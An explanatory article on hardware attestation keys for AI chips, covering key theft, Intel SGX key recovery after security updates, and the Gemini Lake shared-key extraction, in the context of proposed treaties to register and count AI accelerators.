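# Extraction of keys from hardware roots of trust, and revocation after compromise

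## Device keys, attestation and the counting of AI chips

A hardware root of trust is the circuitry, start-up code and secrets in a chip that everything else on the chip relies on and that nothing else checks. It is mainly used for attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and someone checks the signature remotely. Processor makers built attestation for commercial reasons. For example, before uploading patient records to a server rented in another company's data centre, a hospital may want to know that the machine is genuine and runs the right firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages a chip).

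AI chips now have the same mechanisms. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI data centres, calls for accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, to attest to their identity and configuration before anyone sends them sensitive data. Writers on AI policy have since proposed a second use. If every AI chip can attest to its identity, a regulator could keep a register of chips and check remotely that each one is still where its owner declared it to be. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key stored in each chip.

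### The life of a device key

An AI accelerator gets a secret number in the factory, usually in one of two ways. The maker can write the number into fuses, microscopic links in the silicon that can be changed only once, so that the pattern of changed and unchanged links stores the bits. Or the chip can derive the number with a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on accidental differences between pieces of silicon. The chip then regenerates the number at each power-up and keeps no copy while switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of proposed mechanisms, reports that Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 data-centre processor at manufacture. It describes PUFs as a possible way to identify chips, but one that still needs research.

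With symmetric cryptography, the chip and the verifier hold the same key. The chip uses it to compute a short tag over a message, and the verifier recomputes the tag to check it. This needs little circuitry, but anyone who can check the chip's answers can also forge them, which is a problem if the two sides are rival governments. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem. The chip keeps a private key *d* and gives out a matching public key *P*. It computes a signature *s* = Sign(*d*, *m*) on a message *m*, and anyone with *P* can run Verify(*P*, *m*, *s*). The scheme is safe as long as nobody can compute *d* from *P*. Many chips combine the two methods. The number fused into the chip is a symmetric seed, and the start-up code derives the key pair from it, sometimes mixing in a security version number, a counter that rises with each security fix.

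A verifier can't tell from a public key alone whether it belongs to a real chip, so the maker issues a certificate, a small file that holds the chip's public key and identity together with the maker's signature over both. Makers usually use their most important private key, the signing root, to certify intermediate keys, and then use those to sign the chips' certificates. A verifier who knows only the root's public key can follow this chain down to one device.

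When the accelerator is switched on in the data centre, it begins with secure boot. Code fixed in the silicon checks the maker's signature on the firmware before running it, and that firmware checks the next layer. During boot, the root of trust records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each thing it loads. These hashes are the chip's measurements, *M*.

Some months later a verifier wants to know whether this chip is still in service and in order. The exchange runs like this:

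1. The verifier picks a random number *n*, the challenge, and sends it.
2. The chip joins *n* to its measurements and computes *s* = Sign(*d*, *n* ‖ *M*), where ‖ means "joined to". It returns *M*, *s* and its certificate. This is the attestation report.
3. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the signing root, checks the signature against *P*, and compares *M* with the firmware versions it accepts.
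4. The verifier looks for the certificate on the revocation list, a signed and regularly reissued file of certificates that nobody should accept any longer.

The random number *n* stops an owner from recording one valid answer and reusing it indefinitely. If *n* is 256 bits long, the same challenge will practically never occur twice.

All four steps check numbers rather than the chip itself, so a valid report shows only that something able to use *d* computed an answer after the verifier chose *n*. Inferring that the registered chip did so requires assuming that *d* has never left it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on machine identity, includes this assumption in its description of an attestation report, which says the signing key "cannot be extracted from the device". That is an empirical claim about any given product, and it may be false. The revocation list does not help with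 a theft that nobody has noticed.

When a secret leaks, the number of chips whose proofs can no longer be trusted, which engineers call the blast radius, depends on which secret it was. Only one chip holds a given device key, so a leak discredits only that chip. Some makers have also built one shared key into every chip of a model or generation, and a leak of that key discredits all of them. A leak of the signing root is worse, because whoever holds it can issue valid certificates for chips that never existed.

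### Theft, false reports and relays

Attestation can fail in three quite different ways, and people often run them together under the word "spoofing".

The first is key theft, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* as a way to defeat a location check. The owner would read the private key out of a chip, load it onto another chip elsewhere, and have that chip answer the regulator's servers. The second device need not be an accelerator, since an ordinary laptop can compute the signature. The laptop's software also chooses what to put in *M*, so the emulated chip can report whatever firmware the verifier expects.

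An attacker can get a genuine chip to put a valid signature on a false report without extracting its key. A flaw in the start-up code might let altered firmware load while the report gives the measurements of the approved version. Fault injection, which means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or circuitry so that it skips or miscalculates a step, can have the same effect.

In a relay attack, a decoy receives the challenge, forwards it to a genuine chip elsewhere, and passes back the chip's valid answer. No secret has leaked and no check inside the chip has failed, so only the timing can reveal the relay. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives *t* seconds after the challenge came from at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. For ten milliseconds, that is 1,500 kilometres. A detour delays the answer, and O'Gara and colleagues note that a regulator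 can treat a late answer as grounds for suspicion. They worry more about answers that arrive faster than normal, which an owner might arrange by renting a private fibre line that avoids the bends and congestion of the public internet. Ansari considers large-scale, purpose-built relays a theoretical concern so far. Timing would also miss a relay between two buildings in the same city, because ordinary network noise would hide the added fraction of a millisecond.

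Only key theft can go on working after the chip has gone. False reports and relays both need the genuine chip, powered and reachable, at the moment the challenge arrives, because nobody can sign *n* before knowing *n*. Once the owner smashes the chip or ships it somewhere without a connection, the cheating stops. A copied key needs no chip. It runs on as many machines as the thief likes, for as long as verifiers accept the certificate. (There is a borderline case. If an attacker gets a genuine chip to certify a key pair that the attacker made outside it, the false statement leaves behind a portable secret, and for practical purposes that is key theft too.)

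Better firmware can stop false reports if the owner installs it, but no change to the chip can make a copied key secret again. The maker can revoke the key's certificate, but that also cuts off the genuine chip, which uses the same certificate.

### What a register of chips asks of the keys

Most proposals for counting AI chips start with record-keeping. eeNews Europe's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips* summarises a report with Cambridge co-authors that recommended an international registry, with regular audits, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a four-phase "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the first phase, each advanced chip gets a unique identifier and a record that follows it from fabrication to destruction;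 Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with. The second phase adds chain-of-custody records and random audits. On-chip security features, including location checks, come only in the third phase. In the fourth, members withhold advanced chips from states that have not joined.

The most detailed text is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would submit a register of the location, type and quantity of the chips in these clusters, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers where they exist. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Transfers would need 14 days'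 notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so a party could not account for missing chips by claiming that they had failed.

Inspectors can count chips in person without relying on device keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares such visits with remote attestation. Visits are possible immediately but require a degree of access that governments dislike granting. Attestation avoids the visits but relies on the chip's private key, whose extraction Scher and Thiergart call the main security issue. The draft treaty favours visits, on the grounds that remote techniques are immature and that an owner whose chips nobody has located could decline to update their firmware. It allows two to five more years for the development of chips secure enough to monitor without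 gathering them into declared buildings.

If keys are to replace site visits, they have to meet a stricter standard than they do for a cloud customer, who needs to check only one machine for the length of one job. Counting valid answers gives the right number of chips only if every registered key sits in exactly one chip and stays there for years, in buildings the verifier may never enter. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, lists what this requires of the hardware: a burned-in identifier that nobody can change, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and a root of trust that resists side-channel attacks, which recover a secret from clues such as timing or power use. Shavit worries that someone who stole the keys could fake the chip's logs.

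A count based on device keys also misses chips that have no key. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that an evader could add older, unregistered chips to registered hardware, and that training methods that tolerate mixed equipment make this easier.

As of 5 December 2026, no international agreement that registers or counts AI chips is in force. In April 2026, Ansari placed the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, and diplomacy this autumn has dealt with other issues. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an understanding that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, though neither side explained how it would work. In November, ten governments, including the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a San Francisco Declaration, which *UAE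 signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes as an effort to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

The closest thing to a legal duty is the Chip Security Act, an American bill on exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Senate was considering in mid-November whether to include it in the annual defence act. The bill would not necessarily require device keys. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique by a self-described non-expert, quotes a committee version from March under which either periodic on-site audits or location signals from the chip would satisfy the requirement.

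### The owner as adversary

Makers designed attestation for commercial settings, where the owner of the hardware mostly wants it to work. A cloud company that tampered with its own processors would put its customers and its revenue at risk. Under a chip-counting regime, however, the party that holds the chip is the one suspected of tampering. This has some precedent. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions multiplayer games that use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating, where the suspect also owns the device. But a player has little money to spend on an attack, while Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the most capable states, with physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on evading the checks.

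They think existing chips, including the H100, are probably insecure against that opponent. Their evidence is thin, as they more or less concede. They cite an apparent lack of very rigorous testing, but no actual extraction. The makers' own design aims are better evidence. CNAS observes that firms do not typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites an Nvidia white paper to the same effect about the security features on the company's AI processors.

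Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without a stored key. Their program makes the parts of a processor race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they arrive differs enough between chips to serve as a fingerprint. Each check uses a fresh random input that changes the expected result, so an old answer cannot be reused. On 24 of Nvidia's H200 processors, the method identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two. That is a small sample for a scheme meant to cover millions of chips, and nobody has yet shown that a determined owner could not simulate the race. Timing is also a problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and a one per cent variation in that time corresponds to more than 4,000 kilometres of possible distance.

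Another response is to require less of the hardware. Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial firms, well-funded private groups and states, and argues that against states the hardware only has to make tampering detectable, like the seals nuclear inspectors use to show whether something has been opened. This works against a government that would cheat in secret but fears being caught. The drawback is that someone has to inspect the seal in person, which remote attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes putting AI chips in secure enclosures and also inspecting them on site at random, to check for tampering and to confirm that the registered owner still controls the device.

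Ansari also argues that a state laboratory can open and probe one chip, but that doing so to thousands would be economically implausible, and a cheat would need thousands to hide a useful amount of computing power. This seems right as long as every chip holds its own secret and extracting each secret takes a separate physical attack. One of those conditions fails if chips share a key or if software can exploit a design flaw, and Ansari's survey lists several such flaws in SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive code. Ansari thinks a state's more serious option is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or fabrication, which would then be present in an entire production run.

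## Intel SGX: replacing keys after a security update

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program keep some of its code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and that even the operating system is not supposed to read. Researchers have broken into enclaves many times since 2018. *SoK*, a survey of these attacks by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, lists several that expose the keys used to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can sign reports for software that runs outside any enclave. A chip with SGX can abandon its exposed keys and derive new ones from the same built-in secret, so Intel did not have to recall the processors. Verifiers then stop accepting the old keys.

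Intel calls replacing SGX keys after a security update "TCB recovery". The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Intel's count of recoveries had reached 21 by February 2026.

### From a flaw to a new key

A recovery goes through these steps:

1. Someone finds a flaw that could expose an enclave's secrets.
2. Intel fixes the faulty component. This may be the microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor), another piece of signed firmware, or one of the enclaves that Intel itself supplies.
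3. Intel raises that component's security version number (SVN).
4. The owner installs the update. The processor derives new keys from its built-in secret and the new SVN.
5. Intel issues a certificate for the chip's new public key, which states the security level that the key belongs to.
6. Intel publishes a signed file, the TCB information, showing which levels are current for each processor model and which are out of date.
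7. Each verifier compares the level in the chip's certificate with this file and decides whether to accept the report.

The key that Intel certifies in step 5 is the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, a guide for users of a data-analysis product, explains that an Intel enclave generates a separate attestation key on the machine, the PCK certifies that key, and the attestation key signs the attestation reports. Once verifiers reject the old PCK's level, they also reject every attestation key that depends on it.

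Step 7 requires judgement because a fully patched machine may still get a qualified result. For some flaws, Intel returns "ConfigurationNeeded" if the owner has left on hyper-threading, which runs two streams of instructions on one core. Other flaws produce "SWHardeningNeeded", which means that the program inside the enclave needs its own protections. The verifier cannot tell from Intel's data whether the program has them. A verifier that needs a yes-or-no result has to write its own rule for these cases.

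### Keys that can be computed only backwards

After a security update, the repaired firmware still needs the old keys, since the machine may have used them to encrypt files before the update. It also needs new keys that the faulty firmware cannot compute, because an attacker may control that firmware.

A chain of hashes satisfies both. Let *S* be the secret built into the chip, *N* the highest version number that the design allows, and *H* a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The key for version *v* is

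*K_v* = *H*^(*N*−*v*)(*S*),

that is, *S* hashed *N* − *v* times. Higher versions get fewer hashes. With *N* = 5, the keys look like this to a chip running version 3:

| Version | Key | Can version 3 compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | *K*₅ = *S* | No |
| 4 | *K*₄ = *H*(*S*) | No |
| 3 | *K*₃ = *H*(*H*(*S*)) | Yes, it receives this key at start-up |
| 2 | *K*₂ = *H*(*K*₃) | Yes, with one hash |
| 1 | *K*₁ = *H*(*H*(*K*₃)) | Yes, with two hashes |

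Suppose an attacker takes over version 3 of the firmware and copies *K*₃, and the maker then releases version 4. At the next start, unchangeable code reads the new version number, hashes *S* once instead of twice, gives *K*₄ to the firmware and blocks access to *S* until the following restart. To get *K*₄ from *K*₃, the attacker would have to find a value whose hash is *K*₃, and if the keys are 256 bits long there are 2²⁵⁶ candidates. The owner's old files remain readable because version 4 can hash *K*₄ to get *K*₃.

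In this example, version 5 would receive *S* itself, so a flaw in that version could not be repaired. A sensible designer therefore sets *N* far above the number of fixes the chip is likely to need and never releases version *N*.

*TEE* (Anati, 2016), a set of slides by an Intel engineer, describes SGX key derivation as a one-way function of the hardware's root key. Each new firmware security version number (SVN) produces new keys for provisioning (proving the chip's identity to Intel) and for sealing (encrypting stored data). An updated chip can still derive the sealing keys for older SVNs, but a chip with an older SVN cannot derive the newer keys.

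The slides do not specify a hash chain, however. A processor could get the same result by computing each key directly from *S* and *v* and refusing any request for a version above its own. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, the paper in which Intel set out the scheme, describes a rule of this kind for sealing keys, under which an enclave may ask for the key of its own SVN or an earlier one. The difference matters if the code that enforces the rule is faulty. In a strict chain, the updatable firmware never has *S*, so an attacker who tricks it does not get the next key.

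SGX also has more than one counter, so the single number *v* in the formula becomes a list of seventeen. The certificate format in Intel (2020) has room for sixteen component SVNs, plus one for the enclave that uses the PCK. One machine can be ahead of another in one component and behind it in a different one, in which case neither is simply newer.

A machine may still report its old security level after its owner installs a fix. Intel (2021) explains that attestation reflects the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine last started, because an enclave that began under faulty microcode may already have leaked secrets. Owners used to have to restart the machine to raise the reported level. Newer processors have an instruction that raises it without a restart, provided that the owner first shuts down every enclave, but some fixes still need a restart.

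### What has to go right

TCB recovery works only if the flaw is above the point where the chip derives its keys. Most of the attacks that van Schaik and colleagues survey meet this condition, because they read an enclave's memory or capture a derived key as the processor returns it, without exposing the underlying secret. Recovery would fail if a flaw in the derivation code or in the storage of *S* exposed *S* itself, since anyone who has *S* can compute every later key. The base secrets may no longer be secure in at least one Intel family, Gemini Lake, after Intel (2026) acknowledged a researcher's report of extracting a key that protects them. Anati says that nobody can fix hardware in the field, but that new microcode can work around many hardware faults.

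The owner also has to install the update, and for a long time this was the slowest part. Older SGX machines set their keys before the operating system started, so microcode that Windows or Linux loaded later could stop an attack but not change the reported level. The fix had to come in a new BIOS, the start-up firmware supplied by the motherboard's maker. Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six makers and searched them for microcode. Of the roughly 173,000 microcode updates they found, about 5,300 were the first fix for a particular SGX flaw on a particular product. The median delay after public disclosure was 25 days at HP and 125 at Lenovo, and the typical maker took 52. These figures exclude products that never got a fix and measure only the time until an update became available. Users then had to install it by hand, which many presumably never did.

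The delay pushed service providers towards accepting machines they knew were vulnerable. PowerDVD, a program that plays encrypted Blu-ray discs on PCs, trusted machines that Intel's service had marked out of date. Its maker would otherwise have had to turn away paying customers who had never updated their BIOS. Van Schaik and colleagues used publicly known attacks to extract attestation keys from such machines, then recovered the keys that decrypt the discs.

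The last condition is that the verifier checks against current data. *Act now* (Beekman 2025), a post by an engineer at the security company Fortanix, points out that for years a verifier that checked only the signature on the TCB information could accept an old version in which the machine's level still counted as current. Several correctly signed versions are valid at the same time, and such a verifier could not tell them apart. The machine's operator may well supply that file. In Sharemind's product, for example, the client never contacts Intel and gets the verification data from the server it is checking. In April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers that let a verifier tell which version is newest. A verifier can also rely on an outdated revocation list. After researchers built a bot that made fake attestations with a genuine SGX attestation key, Intel updated its lists so that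 verifiers would reject the bot's attestations. It warned that a sample verification tool supplied with the bot used a stored list and would still accept them.

### How long an old level stays acceptable

On 9 August 2022 Intel disclosed flaws that let an attacker read keys out of enclaves. It planned to mark unpatched machines out of date by 7 March 2023, 210 days later. Two months after the disclosure, van Schaik and colleagues found that vulnerable machines still received the best attestation status. They bought a server of an affected type and joined it to the Secret network, a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private by processing them in enclaves. The network accepted the server's attestation and sent the server the master secret shared by all machines in the network. The researchers read this secret out of the enclave and could have used it to decrypt every transaction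 in the network's history. After they reported this, Intel brought enforcement forward for some platforms to 29 November 2022, 112 days after disclosure. Enforcement for many common servers and desktops did not begin until January 2023.

The network replaced its master secret, but anyone who had copied the old one could still read the older transactions. A regulator who only counts chips is in a better position, because an attestation report has little value once the next one is due.

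Intel's default grace period has since become longer. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives two dates for each recovery. For recovery number 20, Intel disclosed the flaws and published new TCB information on 12 August 2025, but only verifiers that requested the "early" data received it. All others kept receiving the older file until 12 August 2026. According to Beekman, whose company sells attestation services and so has some interest in the matter, the old and new files used to overlap by at most six weeks. The overlap grew to six months for the March 2024 recovery and twelve months for the November 2024 recovery.

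Intel delays enforcement because doing it immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users at once. The twelve-month periods that began in November 2024, August 2025 and February 2026 overlap, and the last one runs until 10 February 2027. A verifier that uses Intel's defaults for Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the newer Intel technology that protects whole virtual machines, will have accepted at least one level with publicly known flaws on every day of those 27 months. Not all of these flaws expose keys, but a stricter verifier has to request the early data and deal with the machines that fail.

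Intel can also err by being too strict. Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on the company's forum, admits in the notice *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that an oversight in May 2025 made the early data require a BIOS update on some machines where microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. This is a nuisance for a cloud customer, but under a treaty, a mistake like this could make a compliant country look as if it had failed to update its chips.

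### The secrets that Intel keeps

After a security update, the chip presents a new public key, and Intel must determine whether the key belongs to a genuine processor or to an attacker. Intel can't rely on a signature made with the old key, because the attacker may have that key.

Intel gets around this by keeping a copy of the underlying secret. According to Sharemind, every processor has its own root provisioning key, and Intel knows all of them so that it can support attestation. Intel can therefore compute the PCK that a given chip will have at a given level and certify the public half. The chip also contains a second root secret, which Intel does not know and which is used to derive other keys. The processors in a multi-processor server share a set of platform root keys. Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands* explains that the company registers these keys through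 an online service. Certificates for these servers can include a "Cached Keys" flag, which records whether Intel's registration system stores the platform's root keys.

This store is a far better target than any single chip. A thief who copied it could compute the PCK of every processor whose secret it contains, at the current TCB level and all later ones. Another TCB recovery would not help, because the new keys would come from the same stolen secrets, and the chips' owners could not detect the theft. Even without a theft, Intel could sign as any of these chips, and so could a government with the power to compel Intel. A cloud customer can probably accept this. A rival state whose chips are being counted might object, or might claim that an inconvenient report was forged.

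A chip maker could avoid storing each chip's secret if the chip had a single counter with a ceiling of 64. The factory could compute all 64 public keys in advance, save them and erase the secret. At 64 bytes per key, the keys would take up about four kilobytes per chip, or 40 gigabytes for ten million chips. Intel's use of seventeen counters makes this impractical, since even two possible values for each would give 131,072 combinations per chip. Tracking each component separately therefore reduces security, although it is not obvious that Intel chose the arrangement with this trade-off in mind.

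### Group signatures and individual certificates

When Intel introduced SGX, it did not want verifiers to know which chip had signed a report. Anati and colleagues explain that if a computer used only a few keys over its lifetime, online services could use them to track its owner. Intel therefore used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme. Each chip in a group has its own private key, but verifiers check all the group's signatures with one public key. In the fully anonymous mode, a verifier cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same chip. A second, pseudonymous mode lets a verifier recognise a chip it has seen before.

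Anonymity makes it harder to revoke one chip because the issuer has no serial number to list. If the stolen private key becomes public, the issuer can list the key, and verifiers can test each signature against it. If the issuer has only a suspicious signature, it can list that, and every honest chip must then attach a proof that it did not produce the signature. These proofs take longer as the list grows. If a thief keeps the key secret and signs anonymously, the issuer has little information it can use to revoke the key.

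The remaining option is to act against a whole group. In SGX, a group corresponds to a type of processor at a particular microcode version. TCB recovery under EPID worked by marking the old group out of date while updated chips registered in a new one. That is reasonable when every chip in the group has the same flaw, but when only one key has been stolen, it affects all the other chips in the group too. When the Secret network wanted to keep out vulnerable machines, it had to block entire groups, and it needed Intel's help to identify them because Intel does not publish the list.

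EPID's anonymous mode would also be useless for counting chips, because someone with one copied key could answer a thousand challenges, and the answers would be indistinguishable from those of a thousand different chips.

The newer scheme gives every platform its own certificates, one for each security level. Each certificate contains an identifier that, according to Intel's specification, is the same at every level, so a register could track one chip through any number of recoveries. Each also has a serial number, and Intel can revoke a certificate without affecting other chips. A verifier can now recognise the machine, which a chip-counting regime requires, although people object to this in home computers.

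Under EPID, the verifier sent every report to an Intel service and got back a verdict, so Intel could apply a new revocation centrally. Under the certificate-based scheme, the verifier downloads the certificates and revocation lists and does the checking itself. This is better for a government that does not want an American company to see each of its queries, but a revocation takes effect only when the verifier fetches the new list. Intel removed the EPID service from its technical guidance in June 2025 and now lists the certificate-based scheme as the only one that SGX supports.

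### The end of SGX

In October 2026 Intel announced that it would drop SGX in favour of TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include SGX, and that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Intel had earlier said on an undated support page that it had no current plans to deprecate SGX on its supported Xeon server processors.

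Diamond Rapids is due in 2027 (Roach, 2026, *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*). If "early 2030s" means 2032, a machine bought at launch will have about five years of support, and one bought two years later will have three. TDX may also be affected, because it uses the same PCK certificates as SGX and needs SGX switched on in the host machine (Intel slides, 2024). Intel will therefore have to give later processors another way to sign TDX reports, and verifiers will need to handle both methods while the older machines are in use.

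The keys keep working after Intel stops supporting a processor, but the processor no longer receives fixes. Under Intel's specification, a PCK certificate lasts about seven years and an intermediate certificate about fifteen, and the root certificate is valid until the end of 2049. The survey by van Schaik and colleagues includes Downfall, an attack published in 2023 that can read keys as the processor uses them. Intel issued new microcode that summer for processor families dating back to 2016, but the survey lists the 2015 family, Skylake, as already past the end of its life. Intel also warns that it may not evaluate whether a new flaw affects processors this old, so a verifier might not learn that it does.

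Starting with the first TCB recovery after a product's servicing period ends, Intel's data for that product refers verifiers to a notice that general updates have stopped and that Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. A regime meant to last for decades would have to settle in advance who pays this fee and whether a maker may refuse to offer the service. Otherwise the regulator will have to choose between trusting keys that nobody maintains and removing working chips from remote verification. The draft treaty on superintelligence counts a chip until inspectors have certified its destruction, so under similar rules inspectors would have to go back to site visits for any chips removed from remote verification.

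### What carries over to AI accelerators

SGX's method of deriving keys should transfer to accelerators fairly easily. It needs a secret, a counter and some unchangeable start-up code, and it gives the chip a new key without anyone opening the machine. A new design would do better with one counter than with seventeen, because the maker could then keep only public keys. The certificate that names both a chip and its security level is also worth copying, but EPID is not.

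Some of Intel's delays come from the PC market, where updates pass through motherboard makers and then wait for users to install them. An accelerator maker that sends firmware directly to data centres could be much quicker, but the owner may choose to delay. An owner planning to cheat could hear of a flaw, leave the chips unpatched, copy their current keys and only then install the update. The copies would work until verifiers rejected the old level, which under Intel's default can be a year after disclosure. A regulator should not adopt that default. It could set a deadline of a few weeks and send inspectors to count the chips that miss it. Inspections are expensive, but only those chips would need them.

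The harder problem is that the maker may not agree to fix every flaw. Van Schaik and colleagues list VoltPillager, an attack that disturbs the processor's supply voltage from outside the chip, and note that it falls outside the threats SGX is meant to resist. Their table therefore shows no microcode fix for it on any of the eight processor families they cover. That is defensible for a product whose buyers mostly worry about malicious software. Under a chip-counting regime, however, the suspect has physical access to the chip, and an attack like VoltPillager would be among the first things to try. TCB recovery would help only if the maker had promised to repair such flaws and firmware could repair them.

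## Intel Gemini Lake: individual chip secrets behind a shared key

TCB recovery depends on nobody having the secret from which a chip derives its keys. This is probably no longer true of Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost Celeron and Pentium processors that Intel has stopped making. Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, worked for years to extract the chips' built-in secrets and announced the last step in March 2026. Intel had given each chip its own secrets, as a register of chips would require, but had encrypted them all with one key shared by the whole family. Ermolov reported extracting that key from a single machine.

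### Why the chips share a key

Intel stores chip secrets in fuses, and a well-equipped laboratory can read fuses. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* explains that a burnt fuse looks different from an intact one under an electron microscope, although the examination destroys the chip. Intel therefore encrypts each secret before programming it. If *G* is the shared key, *S_i* the secret of chip *i*, and *F_i* the pattern in that chip's fuses, then

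*F_i* = Enc(*G*, *S_i*).

At start-up, circuitry on the chip uses the shared key *G* to decrypt the fuse value *F_i* and recover the chip's secret *S_i*. Someone who has read only the fuses would have to guess the 128-bit key to recover *S_i*. The encryption also protects the secrets in transit from the facility that generates them to the plants that program the chips.

The weakness is that *G* has to be on the chip as well. If Intel put it in the fuses, the microscope would reveal it along with everything else there, so Intel built it into the circuitry. A factory prints that circuitry onto every chip from one set of masks, so all the chips share the same *G*. A physical unclonable function could in principle give each chip its own *G*.

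Gemini Lake uses this arrangement twice, with two different shared keys:

| Shared key | Where the chip uses it | Secrets it encrypts | Extraction announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse Encryption Key | The management engine, a small separate controller that checks and loads firmware | The chipset key, from which the engine derives its other keys, and the engine's own attestation key | 20 March 2025 |
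| Global Wrapping Key | SGX | The root provisioning key, used for attestation, and the root sealing key, used for stored data | 31 March 2026 |

Neither key decrypts the secrets that the other protects. The management engine uses its attestation key mainly to convince outside services, such as film sellers, that they are dealing with genuine Intel firmware. Intel (2020), a white paper on an earlier flaw in the engine, lists SGX among the technologies that the flaw did not affect, except for a clock and a counter that SGX uses from the engine on PCs. SGX attestation reports depend on the Global Wrapping Key rather than the engine's attestation key.

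### Three announcements in nineteen months

The work relied on the processor's debugging features. Chip makers build in modes that let engineers diagnose faults in a finished chip by watching internal signals and changing settings that are normally fixed. According to heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel meant these modes only for hardware developers under contract. Ermolov used old vulnerabilities to switch them on without permission.

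Intel had planned for such a break-in. According to Positive Technologies, a chip in debugging mode is supposed to withhold its real management-engine secrets and supply a substitute that cannot pass remote attestation. It is also supposed to stay in that mode until someone cuts the power, so that nobody can change its settings and then return it to normal. The researchers got around this with fault injection, which required no soldering or external equipment. They used the chip's own power circuitry to disturb the voltage, and this returned the chip to its normal state with their changes still in place. The chip then released its real secrets, still encrypted, inside the system they had altered.

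Intel published a fix in 2021. Positive Technologies says the fix only makes the attack harder, because the fault lies in the power circuitry and repairing it requires a new chip design.

On 26 August 2024 Ermolov announced that he had extracted both SGX root keys from a Gemini Lake processor. Three days later Intel (2024) replied that the keys were encrypted, that an attacker would have to break the encryption to misuse them, and that even then the result would apply only to the attacked machine. Lauverjat reached much the same view in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, a post on the blog of a company that builds products on enclaves, and added that Ermolov did not dispute it. Ermolov had the encrypted keys (*F_i*) but not the decrypted keys (*S_i*).

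Lauverjat's one reservation, which proved important, was that attestation on all the affected chips now depended on the Global Wrapping Key staying secret. Lauverjat expected that reading the key from the circuitry would be orders of magnitude harder than reading the fuses, and thought a software flaw was the more realistic danger.

In March 2025, Positive Technologies published the management engine's Fuse Encryption Keys for Gemini Lake and a related family, Apollo Lake. The hardware was supposed to let firmware use each key without seeing its value, but Intel had stored the keys under a weaker protection setting, which let the researchers work out the values. Intel had explained in its 2020 paper that it used this setting because one of the secrets the key decrypts has to end up in ordinary memory, where software can use it. Positive Technologies argues that the stronger setting would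 have allowed this too, and guesses that Intel's hardware and firmware teams misunderstood each other. Because all chips in a family share the same key, the researchers had to extract it from only one machine per family.

On 31 March 2026, Ermolov posted that he had the Global Wrapping Key. This made the data he had extracted in 2024 more useful, because anyone who has saved a chip's encrypted root keys can decrypt them once the shared key is known, even if the chip's owner has since installed every update. A cautious verifier should therefore count a chip as exposed from the day someone could first read its fuses, without waiting for news that the shared key has leaked.

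### Old machines or a permanent break

Intel has given nearly the same answer each time. In *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025), Intel says it has mitigated all the vulnerabilities, which researchers reported between 2017 and 2021. It says that the researchers had physical access to their machines and had not installed the latest firmware, and that the machines' manufacturers had skipped steps Intel recommends at the end of production, including write protection for part of the memory that holds the firmware. Intel called the findings "not surprising" and says TDX is unaffected.

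Positive Technologies agrees that the flaws are old, but says no software patch can undo the loss of both the fuse secrets and the key that encrypts them, so people should treat the affected systems as insecure. In a press release, it adds that the chips remain in car electronics, e-readers and small PCs, and that an attacker could plant spyware in them during assembly or repair. It says Intel "refused to take measures" after being notified.

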